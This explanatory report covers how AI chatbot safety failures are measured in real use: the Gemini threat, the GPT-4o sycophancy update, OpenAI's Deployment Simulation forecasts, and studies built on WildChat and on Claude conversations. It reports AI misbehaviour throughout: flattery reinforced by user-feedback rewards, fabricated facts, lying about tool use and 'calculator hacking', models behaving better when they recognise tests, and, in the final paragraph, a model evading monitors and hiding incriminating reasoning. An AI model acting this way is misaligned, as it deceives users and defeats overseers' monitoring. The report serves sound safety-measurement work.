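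The Anthropic study has a stronger safeguard because it includes tests on unseen benchmarks, several of which use different scoring methods. It also includes simulated conversations that were not used to choose the winning methods. In those conversations, the winning methods beat the untrained models in almost every case.

The models in these studies are mostly small. Lee and colleagues retrained one with 2 billion parameters, and ARES repaired one with 1.7 billion. The best evidence on a leading model comes from another part of the Anthropic study, in which Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on a test of ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. Sonnet 5 had optimised for that test, though, so the two models may differ more on failures it didn't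 cover.

Very rare failures are harder to repair this way. A retrained model that responds safely to 1,024 test prompts could still fail on 0.3% of similar ones, and training can't be directed at a failure that never appears in testing. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating tiny failure probabilities, as Angell and colleagues do with importance sampling, so that agents could try to reduce them without waiting for a failure to appear.

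## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Most of the tests so far used prompts that researchers wrote, collected or searched for. It is harder to find out how often ordinary users receive harmful responses, because companies keep nearly all conversations private. Outsiders usually learn of a failure only when a user publishes it or the company admits it.

### A threat from Gemini

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a 29-year-old student in Michigan to die. He had been asking for homework help on the problems of ageing adults. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes the reply, which called him "a burden on society" and ended with "Please die. Please."

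The student told CBS that he had done nothing to provoke the reply. Some internet users suspected a trick, and Google did not answer specific questions about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a reply. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* reports that the user posted a direct link to the conversation, so other people didn't have to rely on screenshots. Google told CBS that the reply was "non-sensical" and broke company policies, and that the company had acted to prevent similar ones. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* quotes another Google statement that this appeared to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation".

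One report like this shows that a chatbot can fail badly in an ordinary conversation despite its training and filters. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody outside Google knows how many similar conversations went well or how many similar replies went unpublished. If only one recipient in a thousand goes public, there are about a thousand such replies for each one reported.

The report also does not establish which kind of rare failure this was. That conversation might have led Gemini to produce a threat half the time, or once in ten million attempts. Google could find out by replaying the conversation many times with the same version of Gemini, but neither of its statements includes such a result.

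### Flattery from GPT-4o

The second incident was a common failure. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the incident.

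The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how an added reward can do this. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its responses to some prompt, and the main reward is $2\beta$ lower for flattery than for a candid answer. Training on that reward alone would cut the share to 1.5%. If the developer adds a reward from user feedback that is $3\beta$ higher for flattery, the total reward for flattery is $1\beta$ higher than for a candid answer, and its share rises to 23%. Training causes this kind of failure,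 whereas most of the failures in earlier sections were ones it hadn't removed.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. None of its release checks tested specifically for flattery, and the model did well on the other automated tests. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who liked it. That trial relied on much the same signal as the new reward, so it was a poor way to find a fault that users enjoy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

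The company's explanation is an early assessment, and the post doesn't report testing it by retraining the model without the feedback reward. But independent evidence supports the idea that users reward this kind of response. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

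OpenAI noticed the flattery within two days because it was common. It did not publish how common, so neither incident yields a failure rate.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI developed a method called Deployment Simulation to get such rates before a release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described and tested it in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They randomly sample recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then grades the reply for each kind of misbehaviour.

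In terms of the earlier formula for a model's overall failure rate, the forecast is

$$\sum_h D_{\text{old}}(h)\,p_{\text{new}}(h)$$

where $h$ is a conversation up to a user's message, $D_{\text{old}}(h)$ is its share of the old model's traffic, and $p_{\text{new}}(h)$ is the new model's failure probability on it. The true rate after release has $D_{\text{new}}$ in place of $D_{\text{old}}$. A forecast can therefore be wrong because people start using the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model will run, such as its search tools.

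Standard tests usually use prompts chosen for their difficulty, so their failure rates don't show how often a model would fail in normal use. They can also be easy to recognise, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. Simulated conversations largely avoid this problem. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of simulated conversations.

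The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

The table shows a selection of the rates per 100,000 chatbot replies for GPT-5.4 and its predecessor in the study, GPT-5.2.

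| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
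| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

Harmful content rates are low, ranging from about 4 to 110 per 100,000 replies. But a service that gave a billion replies a day at the observed rate for self-harm would give 37,000 unsafe replies on that subject daily.

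### How good the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting whether a large change would be an increase or a decrease. For nine kinds of harmful content, Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that earlier models had failed on and that OpenAI uses in its launch decisions. Across three releases, 13 of the rates for these kinds of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the correct direction for 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so for 7.

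The simulation was wrong only about disallowed sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall but which rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were about extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not detect a change. The simulation predicted all three correctly, but from very few flagged replies. A rate of 1.3 per 100,000 is two or three flagged replies in a sample of 200,000.

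For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than chance.

Testing on prompts selected from past failures can overstate improvement, because a new model may handle those prompts better without doing better in general. GPT-5.2 helped with non-violent wrongdoing on 7.7% of Challenging Prompts, and GPT-5.4 did so on 0%. In real use, the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

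Predicting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. However, many rates change little from one model to the next, and for GPT-5.4 the published figures give a median error of about 1.5 both for the simulation and for simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The simulation's forecasts were also too low for eight of the eleven kinds of harmful content, which would make the model look safer than it was.

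Before seeing the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this simple assumption. It didn't. They scored each forecast $p$ by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $K$ is the number of flagged replies among $N$. A lower score is better, and the score is lowest when $p$ equals the observed rate. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average ($p=0.66$ in a test of whether it was better).

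This score gives common misbehaviour much more weight than rare misbehaviour. The simulation lost most on fabricated facts, where it forecast less than half the observed rate, and gained most on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted a threefold rise. It would have been ahead on average if fabricated facts were left out, and much further behind if lying about tools were. When the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 when the change was smaller. So it seems most useful when a new model's behaviour has become noticeably worse or better, though the researchers can only identify those cases afterwards.

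A second registered hypothesis, that the simulation would beat rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, has some support ($p=0.047$). But the researchers corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the results, so they say the test no longer counts as confirmation. They also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts in April 2026, after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were entirely retrospective.

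The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 and observed at 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Because the users' messages were the right ones, any remaining difference from the observed rate had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

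OpenAI says it has since fixed the likely main source of the mismatch. A harder problem is that an agent's actions depend on files and websites that change. For coding agents, the researchers gave another model the original conversation and a copy of the code, and had it imitate the tools' responses. A model shown one real and one simulated transcript did little better than chance at picking the real one. These tests used 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees, whose requests may differ a great deal from other users' requests.

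### Company judges and filtered traffic

The same grader produced both the forecasts and the rates observed after release, so their agreement is not evidence that the grader is right. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 20,000 for self-harm, that alone would add 5 per 100,000, which is more than the observed rate. The error would occur in both the simulation and real use, and would make the forecast look more accurate. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier reports, but the paper gives no false-alarm rates for them.

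The grader can count allowed responses as harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a worse score for hateful content on Challenging Prompts, but attributes this to requests to translate hateful text. OpenAI's policies allow such translations. The grader can also miss harm, particularly when the sign of dishonesty is in the model's written reasoning and a future model might omit that sign.

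The sample includes only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. It excludes business accounts, other companies' products built on the models, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to the user's history. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for the subjects where a harmful reply would matter most.

Each simulation also covers only one reply. If a new model flatters a little more at every turn, users may respond with bolder claims, which won't appear in the stored conversations with the old model. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments. Still, encouraging emotional reliance tends to build up over a conversation, and its forecast rate was only a third of the observed rate.

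### Failures too rare for the sample

If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. A 95% chance would take about 30 million conversations. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If the Gemini threat was as rare as Google suggested, this method would almost certainly have missed it.

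Williams and colleagues also used an automated audit to look for misbehaviour that was not on their list. The audit would have caught calculator hacking in simulated conversations before GPT-5.1 introduced it, and it found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. From these results they conclude that GPT-5.4 had no new form of misaligned behaviour more common than about one in 35,000 replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and calculator hacking is the only real case that supports the assumption.

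The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Statistical forecasts from small test sets could also extend the range. Neither would help with a failure that depends on something absent from past conversations, such as a new tool or an attack that someone finds by automated search after release.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can replay public ChatGPT conversations but not private ones. The best-known public collection is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. To test WildChat as a substitute for private conversations, OpenAI had its newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with real ChatGPT use.

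For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful when nothing better is available, but it would often point to the wrong model.

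*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with five models, found that 95% of predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the people who wrote them had been talking to much older models. Predictions from WildChat were far worse for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

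At the rates seen in real use, 100,000 conversations would contain only about four or five cases of GPT-5.4's rarer kinds of misbehaviour, too few to estimate their rate precisely.

Public prompts allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. They acknowledge that the judge may favour other OpenAI models. Changing the judge to o3 hardly altered the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the same bias.

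### Other published rates

A few other figures from 2025 and 2026 describe real conversations, but each counts something different.

| Source | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Toxic chatbot replies in publicly shared conversations | 1.6% or 3.2% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 card | Replies that break the harassment policy (forecast) | 0.056% |
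| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 card | Replies that break the harassment policy (forecast) | 0.0086% |

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through a link. The classifier Detoxify flagged 1.6% of the replies as toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2%. The same OpenAI tool had flagged 5.18% of replies in WildChat. People choose which conversations to share, so shocking ones may be overrepresented. Toxic wording also isn't always a failure, since it can occur in a translation or a crime story.

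Which chatbot looks worst depends on the classifier. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies and 3.7% of those from xAI's Grok, while OpenAI's tool flagged 3.1% of Claude's and 6.3% of Grok's. Claude's figures come from only 946 conversations. On all five platforms, users who wrote more toxic messages tended to get more toxic replies, so differences between chatbots partly reflect who uses them and what for.

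Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact, for example by agreeing that intelligence agencies were following the user. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. This figure is probably an underestimate, because people who later regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

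The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all traffic is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice.

The company's own models also judged the conversations in this study. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one severity level of the human ratings more than 95% of the time. Many moderate cases could still have been rated severe, or the reverse, which could considerably change a rate as small as 0.076%. An initial filter removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent, so the study doesn't cover harmful requests.

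Claude had 76 severe cases per 100,000 conversations, while GPT-5.4 reinforced delusions, mania or paranoia in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies. These rates don't show that either chatbot is safer, because one is per conversation and the other per reply, and the Claude category also includes invented information.

Even figures from the same company can be impossible to compare. OpenAI's forecast for harassment fell from 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next family. But OpenAI had changed its simulation in between, and when it ran both models through the new version, it expected about the same overall amount of harmful content from each. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that harmful responses about mental health will fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The forecasts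 don't account for the separate filters that block some harmful replies, so users should see fewer of them than forecast.

In a check on GPT-5.5, the new simulation's median error was a factor of 1.2. The check replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, so it measured how realistic the simulation was, not how well it predicts a new model. OpenAI could not fairly compare its published GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release because of the same changes to the simulation.

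OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card also reports that Astra is better than Sol at evading monitors when testers push it to, and less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor in the simulation relied on that reasoning, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour was harder to detect.
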